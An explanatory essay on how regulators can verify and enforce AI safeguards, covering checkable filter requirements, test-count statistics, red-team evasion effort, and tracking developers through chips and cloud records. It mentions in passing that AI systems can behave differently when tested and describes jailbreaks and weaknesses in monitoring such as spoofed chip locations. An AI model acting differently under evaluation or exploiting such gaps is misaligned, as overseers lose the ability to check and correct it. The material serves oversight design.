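# Monitoring and enforcing technical safeguards in privately written AI code

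## Why privately written AI code is hard to oversee

Monitoring and enforcing AI safeguards means checking whether AI developers have put in the safeguards that a law or agreement requires, and penalising them if they have not. A safeguard is a protective technical measure, such as a filter on a system's outputs, training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, a log of its activity or a control that shuts it down. The developer may be a company with thousands of employees or a single programmer who modifies a model that someone else has trained. The inspector who does the checking may be a regulator, a government institute, an international body, or an auditor acting for one of them. Verification means gathering evidence that justifies an outsider's confidence that the developer is following the rule.

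Binding rules on AI already exist. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper on recording the data that enters and leaves AI computing clusters, cites laws from China, the European Union and California on acceptable uses, transparency and testing, the oldest from 2023. Suppose a law also required every AI system on the market to contain a filter against requests for help with making weapons. Enforcing it would require a way to check whether a given system has the filter.

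The example company, an invented developer, has trained a model of 100 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens (short words or parts of longer ones), has annual revenue of €1 billion, and is legally required to screen all its traffic with such a filter. It can declare that it does so, but the code is on its own machines, where only its employees can see it. A customer who asks a few weapons questions and gets refusals has some evidence that the company complies, but less than it seems. The refusals may come from the model's training, with no filter running. Even if there is a filter, it may cover the public website but not the interface that business customers use, or the company may remove it by next week.

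### What an AI system consists of, and where a safeguard can sit

The system that the example company sells has four main parts. The first is program code, the instructions that programmers write and other programmers can read line by line. Some of it runs the training, and some runs the finished model. The second is the training data, here the 20 trillion tokens. The third is the weights, the 100 billion numbers that training adjusts step by step until the model predicts its data well. The weights determine most of what the model does, but nobody can read them like code. They contain no line that forbids, for example, answering a question about nerve agents. The fourth is the ordinary software around the model, which passes in each customer's request, adds standing instructions, keeps accounts and logs, and can check an answer before the customer sees it.

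A safeguard can sit in any of these places. The company can remove weapons material from the data before training. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, which changes the weights. It can add a filter to the surrounding software, often a second, smaller model that checks each request and answer. Some safeguards are outside the product entirely, such as an internal rule against releasing a model before it passes a safety test.

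What an inspector can examine depends on where the safeguard is located. The evidence of data cleaning is mostly in the company's records of how it prepared the data. Refusal training is visible in the model's behaviour and in the training records, but inspectors can't read it from the model's internals. A filter is the easiest safeguard to find because it is a named program in the code. It is also the easiest to disable, because changing one setting can let some traffic bypass it, as easily by accident as on purpose.

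### Four features of AI development

Regulators of older dangerous technologies could visit the buildings where the work was done. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a law-review article that predates today's large language models, argued that AI is hard to regulate in advance because its development can be discreet, diffuse, discrete and opaque.

*Discreet* development needs little visible infrastructure. Nuclear technology and the mass production of goods such as cars required expensive facilities that only governments and large corporations could afford, and the people who ran them had to work on site, so regulators had little trouble learning who was creating a risk and where. Scherer contrasted this with AI, where a programmer with a modern personal computer and an internet connection could contribute to a project from a dorm room. He thought this was the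 most jarring difference between AI and older sources of danger.

Development is *diffuse* when the people working on one component are far apart and may not belong to the same organisation. Scherer's example was scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code that anyone can propose changes to. On one day in April 2015, nine users made nineteen changes to it. Their profiles listed at least four countries, and some listed no location.

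AI components are *discrete* when different people design them at different times without coordinating. Few if any developers build an AI system entirely from their own code. People who contribute to a free library usually cannot know who will use it or for what, and a developer who buys a finished component may know little about how its maker wrote it.

*Opaque* means that the system's inner workings can stay secret and may be hard to reverse-engineer, or reconstruct from the finished product. Scherer contrasted this with a car, which has about 30,000 parts, but whose designers, parts makers and mechanics all understand how those parts fit together. With a complex AI system, both consumers and the firms that build on the system and resell it might miss a flaw.

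Scherer was pessimistic about national rules because participants in one project may live in several countries with no contract between them, and a firm that finds its own country's rules intrusive could move the work abroad, since it needs little equipment. A commentary from the technology-ethics institute IEET judged diffuseness and opacity the most serious of the four obstacles, diffuseness because it requires worldwide coordination, which has a poor record on climate change and nuclear proliferation. The ranking differs for the example company's filter. Diffuseness matters less because everyone knows where the company is, so opacity is the main obstacle, followed by discreteness if the filter is a component from an outside supplier.

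Scherer did not think oversight was hopeless, though. People can develop AI in dorm rooms, but he thought the important work would not necessarily happen there. Google had paid $500 million for the British company DeepMind in January 2014, one of more than a dozen AI and robotics firms it bought in two years, and the other large technology companies had big projects of their own. He argued that scale, money and staff give developers an advantage, which would be greater still if computing power turned out to be crucial. The leading developers would then be large, highly visible corporations and governments, much like the sources of risk in the twentieth century. IEET agreed, but added that such firms, though easier to regulate, have considerable lobbying power.

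### Could anyone build it unnoticed?

The argument over secret development predates Scherer's article. In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010) rejected regulation because AI brings military advantage, so a country that held its researchers back would hand power to worse regimes. He also argued that even within one country it would be very difficult to stop individuals from doing the research. He wanted the United States government to fund "friendly" AI instead, meaning AI that does not endanger people, in the hope that it would arrive before dangerous AI.

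Public funding for safety research appeals to people who doubt that inspection can work, because it needs no inspectors. Scherer saw two weaknesses in it. Private investment would far exceed any plausible public budget, and safety research has no effect until developers build the results into their systems, so some mechanism must still encourage or oblige them to do so. Even if public money pays for a better filter, someone still has to check whether the example company runs it.

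Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, surveyed the wider debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks. They reported that McGinnis and the economist James Miller both considered AGI much easier to develop unnoticed than nuclear weapons. Miller added that if secret programmes are that easy, most nations might break a treaty against them. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that cutting-edge research tends to need major investments, which even fairly modest surveillance might plausibly detect. But they later repeated, without objecting, the claim that AGI needs much less infrastructure than nuclear weapons do. They still generally favoured regulation, because they thought an arms race would be among the worst outcomes, but they left open which form of regulation would work best.

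The growth of training compute, the computing power used to make a model, has since settled part of this dispute. Scherer gave the speed of a typical 2012 laptop as 50 billion operations a second, and that of Tianhe-2, the fastest supercomputer of late 2014, as nearly 34 million billion. Training the example company's model takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, at the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. The laptop would need more than seven million years to do this, and Tianhe-2 about eleven years at full speed. The comparison is rough, since AI training uses less precise arithmetic than supercomputer rankings measure. Nobody trains such a model from scratch in a dorm room, so the condition that Scherer attached to his counterpoint has come true. Developing the largest models is no longer discreet, because it takes large numbers of specialised chips, which leave a visible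 trace. Moving abroad is also harder than he supposed, because the machines have to be located somewhere, even when the developer only rents them.

Much of Scherer's 2016 account still holds. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose weights its maker has published, and change it by fine-tuning, which is brief additional training that costs a tiny fraction of the original run. People can still do that kind of work in a dorm room. Developers still assemble systems from other people's components. The systems are, if anything, more opaque than they were. Scherer suggested a law requiring companies to publish the code and specifications of the AI systems they sell, but most of a modern model's behaviour depends on weights that nobody can read, even if they are published.

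A visible data centre does not show what the software inside it does. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* updates the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. After a covert Soviet nuclear test, British and American weather aircraft picked up radioactive samples on paper filters within days and weeks. By contrast, the cost-efficient advances of Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek came as a shock. Outsiders knew that DeepSeek existed but misjudged how far it had got. A missing safety filter is even harder to notice from outside, because the building looks the same with or without it.

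### Three questions and three kinds of developer

An inspector must establish who is developing AI that the rule covers, whether the safeguard is present and works, and whether it is still there later. Good evidence on one of these questions can be useless for the others.

A government can require developers to register so that it knows who is developing AI. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) observes that most work on AI governance concerns what the rules should be, and argues that law must also provide the means to make and apply them. One of her examples is a register of frontier models (the most capable ones). An inspector can get a company's name and address from a register, but can't learn from it whether the company's filter works.

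Checking that a safeguard is present and works requires evidence from inside the company. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* (2026) distinguishes checking whether a developer has truthfully declared what its machines computed from checking whether the declared computation complies with the rules. The example company could account for every operation in its training run and still have no filter. It could also have a filter that exists in the code but hasn't been switched on, or one that runs on every request but misses half the dangerous ones.

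Developers change their software constantly, so what an inspector finds in March may be false by April. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), on how to police an agreement that limits certain research, considers having an AI system screen all the code at high-risk organisations. One difficulty it lists is that outside inspectors would have to confirm that the right review happens every time it is needed. This is a much larger task than showing that a check took place once.

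How hard oversight is depends heavily on the developers' attitude, as Baum (2017) pointed out in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*. Outsiders who impose measures on developers generally assume that the developers would not choose the safe design themselves, so they need a way to ensure compliance and punish breaches. But a measure's success can depend on how developers react to it. Laws that make dog owners clean up after their dogs mostly work, although the authorities rarely enforce them. Some believe a ban on flag burning would lead to more of it, because burning a flag would become a protest. Baum's point is plausible but not backed by measurements, since neither example comes from AI and the flag case is conjecture. Sotala and Yampolskiy had similarly observed that rules may fail if AI researchers regard them as an annoyance and follow only the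 letter. A company that believes in its filter will test it after every update, rather than just install whatever passes the inspection as a resentful company would.

Developers who break the rule also differ in this way, and the inspector needs different evidence for each kind. A careless developer means to comply but fails to. For instance, an update might disconnect the example company's filter from one of its products without anyone noticing. Such a company will usually answer questions honestly and hand over its records, so a competent audit finds the fault and the company repairs it.

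A known developer is much harder to oversee when it conceals the problem. The company knows that the filter is missing or weak, perhaps because it slows the service or annoys paying customers, and misleads the inspector. The inspector can then place little trust in the company's statements or any records it could have altered. The inspector needs evidence that the company does not control, or several sources that would be difficult to falsify consistently. At first, an outsider may be unable to tell a concealing company from a careless one. An inspector can also push a careless company into concealment by penalizing honest mistakes so heavily that managers prefer to hide them.

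*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* assumes that an agreement would likely require organisations posing a significant risk to declare themselves and accept monitoring. A developer who never registers or responds to inquiries would avoid every measure that depends on that declaration. Inspectors cannot use powers to read code or question staff until they have found the developer. If the developer trained a large model from scratch, the computing involved may reveal them. If they fine-tuned an open-weight model on rented or home equipment, the first sign of them may be the finished system, already in use.

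## Stating a required safeguard so that it can be checked

Suppose a law required only that AI systems be safe. An inspector who visited the example company would not know what to look for, because "safe" leaves open which harms count, how likely they are allowed to be, and how hard people are trying to misuse the system. If the company insisted that its system was safe, the inspector could point to no result that proved otherwise. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a book chapter on how specific AI regulation should be, uses almost the same wording, "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", as an example of a principle, and compares principles to telling drivers to go at a reasonable speed.

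Adding a test doesn't solve this if the test measures the wrong thing. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI models, recounts how an American drug company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide in 1937. The company's laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. It contained a poison used as antifreeze, and it killed more than 100 people. An inspector could have confirmed that the laboratory had done all its tests without discovering that the liquid was poisonous.

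*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists "operationalization", the translation of legal requirements into concrete technical procedures or standards, among the field's unsolved problems. One method, which other industries used before AI developers did, is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four parts: objectives that the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for the arguments, and a scope (the conditions in which the case holds).

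Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, apply the method to a hypothetical AI assistant. They start with the broad claim that the assistant does not raise the risk of large-scale harm above a set threshold, then divide it into narrower claims until people can examine each one. One of these is that the test requests represent what users seeking help in causing such harm would ask.

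Each claim also needs a pass rule, which states before the test what result counts as compliance. Otherwise the company and the inspector will argue about what the result means after seeing it. *Certified Safe* borrows its division of labour from American aircraft certification, in which the regulator lists the requirements and the developer plans an experiment to demonstrate each one. The company contributes its knowledge of the system but does not choose its own pass mark. According to the proposal, writing requirements that are demonstrable, specific and comprehensive is a major challenge. These aims are in tension because a list of precise items can easily omit the one that matters, as the sulfanilamide laboratory's list did.

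### Three kinds of safeguard

Developers can build a safeguard into the model through training, put it in the software around the model, or make it part of how the organisation works. OpenAI's safety report on the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max separates model-level measures, such as safety training, from product-level ones, such as limits on network access. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that regulation should often focus on a developer's procedures and activities too. Some risks, such as an employee sabotaging a safety-critical system, don't depend on a model's properties.

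The evidence that a model received refusal training is in the company's records, which include the training examples, the log of the run, and copies of the weights saved before and after. If the two copies respond differently to the same dangerous requests, the training changed something. To find out whether the training works, the company needs a red team, people whose job is to get past the safeguards. A company might train an early version to refuse, then fine-tune it for customer service without checking that the refusals survived. The safeguard would then exist only in the company's records, which would be genuine but would describe a model it no longer sells.

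An inspector can confirm that a software safeguard such as a filter is present by examining the program, the settings that switch it on, and records of it processing live requests. To measure how well the filter works, the inspector can send it harmful requests and count how many get through. A filter may run all day with its threshold set so high that it rarely blocks anything. Activity logs are similarly ineffective if nobody reads them.

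Organisational practices include testing before release, security and incident response. Dated documents and interviews with the responsible staff can show that a practice exists. Its effect is harder to prove because the events it guards against are rare. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, propose that risk assessments should determine whether and how a company releases a model. This suggests that an inspector should look for an occasion when a bad test result delayed or changed a release. If the company always tests after announcing the launch date, and no result has ever changed anything, the testing is probably a formality.

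Incident response is easier to test, because an inspector can report a hole in the filter and time the repair. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, a hypothetical developer promises to correct the system within a month of seeing risk rise towards the threshold. Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary, but any fixed period gives an inspector a deadline to check.

Some safeguards combine all three kinds. The same developer pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around the safeguards. It adds the reported jailbreaks to the training data of both the assistant and the filters, and updates the models every 24 hours. An inspector would need to check separately that someone handles the reports, that the retraining happens and that the updated filter reaches customers.

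### Prescribing a design, a result or a plan

A legislator can require the same safeguard in several ways. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, written for American regulation of high-hazard industries, distinguishes rules that require a particular means from rules that require a particular end. A design rule would require the example company to run a filter on every request and answer. A result rule would let it use any method, as long as no more than 1% of weapons requests got through. The law could also require the company to publish and follow its own safety plan.

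Design rules are the easiest to check. *From Principles to Rules* notes that specific rules are often cheaper to enforce and give companies more certainty about what is legal. They also suit small developers, who may have nobody to devise a method. But the legislator has to choose the method in advance, and companies may comply without caring whether it works. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, cite a ban on using race as a variable in AI models. A model could still discriminate by relying on postal codes that correlate with race. Similarly, the example company could install exactly the filter that the law describes and still let most weapons requests through.

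Supporters of result rules want companies to be free to find better or cheaper methods. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, accepts the theoretical advantages but urges regulators to look closely at enforcement and unintended consequences. A result rule depends on accurate measurement, which companies can game. Volkswagen's diesel cars met emission limits in the laboratory because their software recognised the test, but they polluted far more on the road. AI systems can also behave differently when tested, which is a reason to keep checking them in use.

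Coglianese and Crum doubt that uniform performance tests can work for general-purpose AI, because it has too many uses. They make an exception for narrow functions, such as an AI-assisted car brake, which can be held to the same test as any other brake. A weapons filter also has a narrow function, so in this respect it is more like the brake than the chatbot it protects. Their objection would apply much more strongly to a rule that the whole system must cause no serious harm.

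Binding companies to their own plans is an older idea than modern AI. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Coglianese and Lazer described rules that require firms to do their own planning and write internal rules, without specifying technologies or results. Coglianese and Crum favour this approach for AI because the technology is varied and changes quickly, and developers know more about it than regulators do. A company can revise its plan when the technology changes, and the plan can cover practices that no legislator thought of. The drawback is that the company writes the rules it must follow.

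A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex illustrates the problem. The model, released in February 2026, was the first that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's published safety plan. Fortune (2026) reported that the plan bars OpenAI from releasing such models without safeguards. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law. It argued that the rating triggered special safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have implemented them. OpenAI told Fortune that the group had misread the plan, but also called the plan's wording "ambiguous". According to Fortune, OpenAI read the plan as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work alone on long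 tasks. In July, Fortune reported, some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had complied with the same kind of safeguard, this time for large-scale use inside the company.

Even full access to OpenAI's code would not have settled the February dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what the plan required. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* concludes more broadly that companies write the standards others grade them against, and that their commitments seem to give way when they conflict with a release. The Midas Project looks for violations, so its cases can't show how often companies keep their word. OpenAI itself, however, acknowledged that the plan was ambiguous. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring every commitment in a plan to state what triggers it, what safeguard it requires and what counts as passing. It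 could also interpret unclear wording against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts.

*From Principles to Rules* recommends that legislators decide separately how specific each requirement should be, and predicts that the right level will change over time. American nuclear regulators began with detailed rules and moved towards principles from the 1990s, because the rules were burdensome and had not prevented the Three Mile Island accident. AI rules could instead become more specific as people learn which safeguards work.

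### The filter duty as four claims

An inspector can turn the example company's filter duty into four claims, three about design and one about results.

| Claim | Evidence | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|
| The filter exists | The program, its settings and records of it running | The inspector identifies the version in use and watches it block a test request |
| It covers every route to the model | A list of all routes (website, app, business interface, staff tools) and a test request through each | The filter blocks the request on every route |
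| It blocks at least 99% of a defined class of requests | A random sample from the class, with the filter's decision on each request | No misses in 299 tests |
| It keeps logs | Entries giving the time, route, filter version and decision | Every test request appears in the log with the correct decision |

The coverage claim has to apply to every route. If an unfiltered route carries 5% of the dangerous requests, those requests get through however good the filter is, and people who learn about that route will switch to it. The company supplies the list of routes, so the inspector should compare it with another record, such as a list of the products that customers pay for.

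A claim that a product blocks weapons-related requests needs a precise definition of "weapons-related", which could otherwise include a request for help with a school essay on gas attacks in the First World War. A usable definition might cover requests for practical help with making, obtaining or delivering chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, in any language the product supports, with examples of requests that do and don't count. The regulator can test the definition by asking two specialists to sort the same requests separately. If they often disagree, the definition needs more work.

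The inspector must also decide what counts as a miss. Clymer and colleagues grade answers on a scale from 0, no help at all, to 1, as helpful as the model would be without safeguards. A yes-or-no pass rule needs a cut-off on such a scale, and a lenient one would turn many misses into passes. The inspector can keep the model's own refusals out of the count by recording the filter's decisions separately, or by connecting the filter to a version of the model that answers everything. A filter that blocks every request would pass the test, so the law may also need to limit how many harmless requests a filter blocks.

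Finally, each claim needs a date and a software version, since a later update can make it false. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases for AI alignment (making systems act as their developers intend) for rarely treating safety as a task that lasts the system's whole life. However, the example by Clymer and colleagues includes a claim that the safeguards will stay in place and remain effective.

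### How many clean tests are enough

The figure of 299 comes from a short calculation. Suppose the filter misses a fraction p of the requests in the class. It then blocks a randomly chosen request with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, it blocks two in a row with probability (1 − p)², and n in a row with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

This is the chance that the inspector sees no failures even though the filter fails at rate p. For a filter that misses 1%, the chance of passing 100 tests is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so 100 clean tests are weak evidence. To bring the chance down to 5%, the inspector needs

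n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

which rounds up to 299 tests. The same calculation for a miss rate of 0.1% gives 2,995. A handy approximation is 3/p, so a standard ten times stricter needs about ten times as many tests.

If a filter passes 299 tests without a failure, the result supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that its failure rate is under 1%. This means that a filter with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass all 299 tests at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the claim is 95% likely to be true.

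A rule that allows no misses often fails good filters. A filter that misses 0.5% of requests, half the legal limit, would pass all 299 tests only 22% of the time. Allowing one miss in 473 tests gives the same 95% confidence and raises that filter's chance of passing to 32%. The inspector must choose between such rules before testing and count every attempt. If the company could retake the 299-test examination with fresh questions, a filter that misses 1% of requests would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten tries.

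### When the tests do not resemble real use

The formula assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the inspector writes ten questions and rewords each about thirty times. A filter that catches one wording will probably catch most of the others, so in the worst case the inspector has effectively run only ten tests. Ten tests without a failure support only the claim that the filter fails less than 26% of the time.

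The sample must also resemble the requests that people send. If 90% of weapons requests are in English and the filter blocks all of those but misses half of the requests in other languages, its true miss rate is 5%, five times the limit, yet it will pass every English-only test. Running 2,995 English tests would make the result look more certain without making it more accurate.

Hostile users cause more trouble because they look for requests that work rather than choosing them at random. By the same formula, someone who makes 299 independent attempts against a filter that misses 1% has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. Attackers also learn from failures and share successes. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as an automatic or trivially easy way to rewrite any question so that the model answers as if it had no safeguards. For anyone who has one, the miss rate is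 close to 100%, whatever rate the random sample gave.

They therefore measure the effort needed to evade the safeguards. Members of a red team try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer plots how many answers each person obtains against the time spent on evasion. In the main test, the developer adds the time each person would have lost to a ban instead of actually banning accounts, which would interrupt the work. The result depends on further claims that an inspector would have to check. The red team must be more competent on average than the novices it stands in for, whom the safety case defines as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. It must also be motivated, because a weak or poorly motivated team would make almost any filter look effective. The safeguards in the test must be no stronger than those that customers encounter.

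For the example company, a regulator could keep the 299 random tests to catch careless failures and also require that a skilled red team need at least a set number of hours to get past the filter. Choosing that minimum is harder than calculating the number of tests. Clymer and colleagues propose a model for judging whether the effort would deter misuse, but it relies partly on experts' estimates of how long would-be attackers are willing to keep trying.

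## Finding developers through their computing power

Before an inspector can ask the example company about its filter, someone has to know that the company is training a model large enough for the law to cover. The company's program code reveals little, since it would fit on a laptop, but the training needs thousands of specialised chips running for months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why regulators so often start with computing power. Outsiders can detect a large training run because it needs buildings and a great deal of electricity. Governments can keep chips from a buyer through export controls and licences. Computing power can also be measured, so a law can set the amount at which duties apply.

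Few firms make advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging of AI chips. Three firms make the fast memory these chips use, and the Dutch company ASML alone builds the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. The research group Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Some countries register more cars than that, so a complete list of chips and their owners is at least imaginable.

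### From a model's size to its chips

The usual estimate of training compute is

FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × tokens.

The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. The model does one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more operations. For the example company, this gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

Suppose the company trains on 4,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of AI computing power. An H100 can in theory do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but it spends some of that time waiting for data and for other chips. If it averages 40% of that peak, it does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together, the 4,000 chips do 1.6 × 10¹⁸ a second and finish in 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days.

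The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities". The example company's training run is 20% over that threshold. A 2023 American executive order required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and the company's run is 12% of that. Another order revoked the 2023 order in January 2025.

The table shows how long clusters of different sizes take to reach each threshold at the same speed. The power figures use Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW).

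| H100 chips | Power | Days to reach 10²⁵ | Days to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 289 | 2,894 |
| 4,000 | 4 MW | 72 | 723 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 29 | 289 |
| 32,000 | 32 MW | 9 | 90 |

A threshold applies to total operations, but outsiders see the size of the facility. A developer with 1,000 chips can cross the European threshold in under ten months without running a conspicuous building. Reaching 10²⁶ operations within a year takes about 8,000 chips, which are much harder to overlook.

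These estimates are rough. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that performing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would require around 60,000 H100s, nearly twice the figure in the last row. It assumes that the chips run at 34% of their peak, which explains only part of the gap. An error of that size hardly matters for a model ten times over a threshold, but for the example company it could determine whether an inspector thinks the law applies.

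### Who keeps the records

Several parties hold records that could lead an inspector to the company, and two studies from 2026 rate how usable these records are. Ansari classified 20 mechanisms by readiness as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rated ten checks by how established they are and how hard they are to evade. In their taxonomy, Koopmanschap and Barten separate keeping new chips under control, finding hidden ones and watching those already under control, and ask how small a facility can be before each task becomes unmanageable.

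| Record or check | Who holds the data | Ansari | Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and shipping papers | Chip makers, sellers, customs | Trade data: currently deployable; full chip register: near-term | Relatively established; low effectiveness |
| Location check by signal delay | Chip makers | Near-term | Novel; high effectiveness |
| Customer identity checks | Sellers and cloud providers | Near-term | Established; medium effectiveness |
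| Cloud usage records | Cloud providers | Currently deployable | Novel; medium effectiveness |
| Power use | Utilities and data centres | Currently deployable for coarse detection | Not rated |
| Site visits | Inspectors | Currently deployable | Established; high effectiveness |

Some of the disagreement arises because the ratings cover different things. Ansari rates the usage records that cloud providers already collect for billing, while Avellar and Grunewald rate an audit of those records for export enforcement, which nobody yet carries out. Avellar and Grunewald call customer checks established because chip exporters already do them, while Ansari considers checks by cloud providers, who would need to coordinate with each other. Neither set of ratings comes from trials. Ansari worked from published literature, and Avellar and Grunewald describe their effectiveness ratings as their own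 judgement.

### Following the chips

Nvidia sells some AI chips directly to the companies that use them. Others pass through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or through a few large distributors who supply a scattered network of resellers. Each seller has invoices, shipping papers and serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald propose using these records to trace a random sample of chips from the manufacturer to the building where they end up. They rate the method's effectiveness as low because smugglers can forge documents and hide behind obscure corporate structures.

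Customs records provide less detailed evidence. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest looking for regions that suddenly import far more high-performance chips than their declared data centres need. A central register of chips and their owners would make such comparisons easier. Avellar and Grunewald want the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, to create one.

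Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about tracking new chips than about finding hidden ones. They think that tracking every chip from the factory to a monitored building would be technically sufficient, even if the law covered fairly small clusters, because so few factories can make the chips. But they do not analyze legal and commercial obstacles, and tracking new chips would not cover the millions already sold.

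Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China in general, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. Many of the unknown owners may have bought their chips lawfully, so this is not an estimate of smuggling. It does limit how large a hidden cluster could be, but only loosely, because a million chips would fill 250 clusters the size of the example company's.

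Chip makers could also check where a chip is after selling it. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip answers with a secret key that identifies it, and the server times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no signal is faster, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't prove the chip is far away, because ordinary network delays can also cause it. The method therefore needs servers near the places where the chips are supposed to be.

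Engineers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing the technology. Ansari puts the cost at under $1 million over several years, while Avellar and Grunewald, citing the same earlier study, put it at under $1 million for the chip software plus $2.5–12.5 million a year for the servers. Either amount is small for a large chip maker. The technical weaknesses are more serious. Chips in a crate or a warehouse cannot reply, and Avellar and Grunewald warn that a capable adversary could interfere with the timing or take over a server. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider protecting the secret key the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location.

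In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act, a proposed American law, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

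By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but Congress still had to pass the package. The law might not lead to signal-based checks. The March text, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, gives the government a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, but "periodic on-site audits or inventories" would count as one.

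Another of Avellar and Grunewald's proposals needs no new technology. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If an owner has secretly moved 5% of its chips, a request for 59 random ones has about a 95% chance of including at least one that it can't produce. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, because data centres already replace faulty chips, about 0.45% a year in one fleet of 1,056. But at that rate the example company would replace only 18 of its 4,000 chips a year, so a request for 59 would be a noticeable burden. The method is better for estimating losses across many owners than for clearing a single owner of suspicion.

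### Data centres and their customers

The operator of a data centre knows how many chips it houses and how much electricity they use. Heim and colleagues describe a European rule that already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy performance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the power draw of one H100 as 700 watts, so the example company's chips alone need 2.8 megawatts. A data centre in the EU that housed them would have to report, but an inspector reading the report would learn only about its energy use, not who was training which models.

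The revoked American order targeted AI more directly. It required owners to report a computing cluster's existence and location if its chips could together do more than 10²⁰ operations a second and had fast enough connections. The example company's cluster has a peak of about 4 × 10¹⁸, or 4% of that limit, so the company would not have had to report it, even though its model is over the European training threshold.

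Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and studied the privacy policies of others. Providers collect customers' names, payment details and internet addresses, although customers can falsify much of this. Providers also record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Customers would find these billing records difficult or impossible to alter, because the provider makes them. Many providers also measure power use and the traffic between machines. Providers generally don't inspect customers' code or data.

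A name and a credit card are not enough to vet a customer who wants thousands of chips. Avellar and Grunewald recommend stricter checks for high-risk chip purchases, which cloud providers could copy. The seller collects the buyer's registration documents, the names of its ultimate owners and directors, the site where it will use the chips and its stated purpose. The seller then compares the names with official sanctions lists and looks for hidden links in company records. This can expose a front company, but only if the records are accurate. Because the checks happen before the sale, they can't prevent a respectable buyer from breaking the rules later.

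Providers can then add up what each customer uses. Avellar and Grunewald give the calculation as

FLOP = peak speed × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips.

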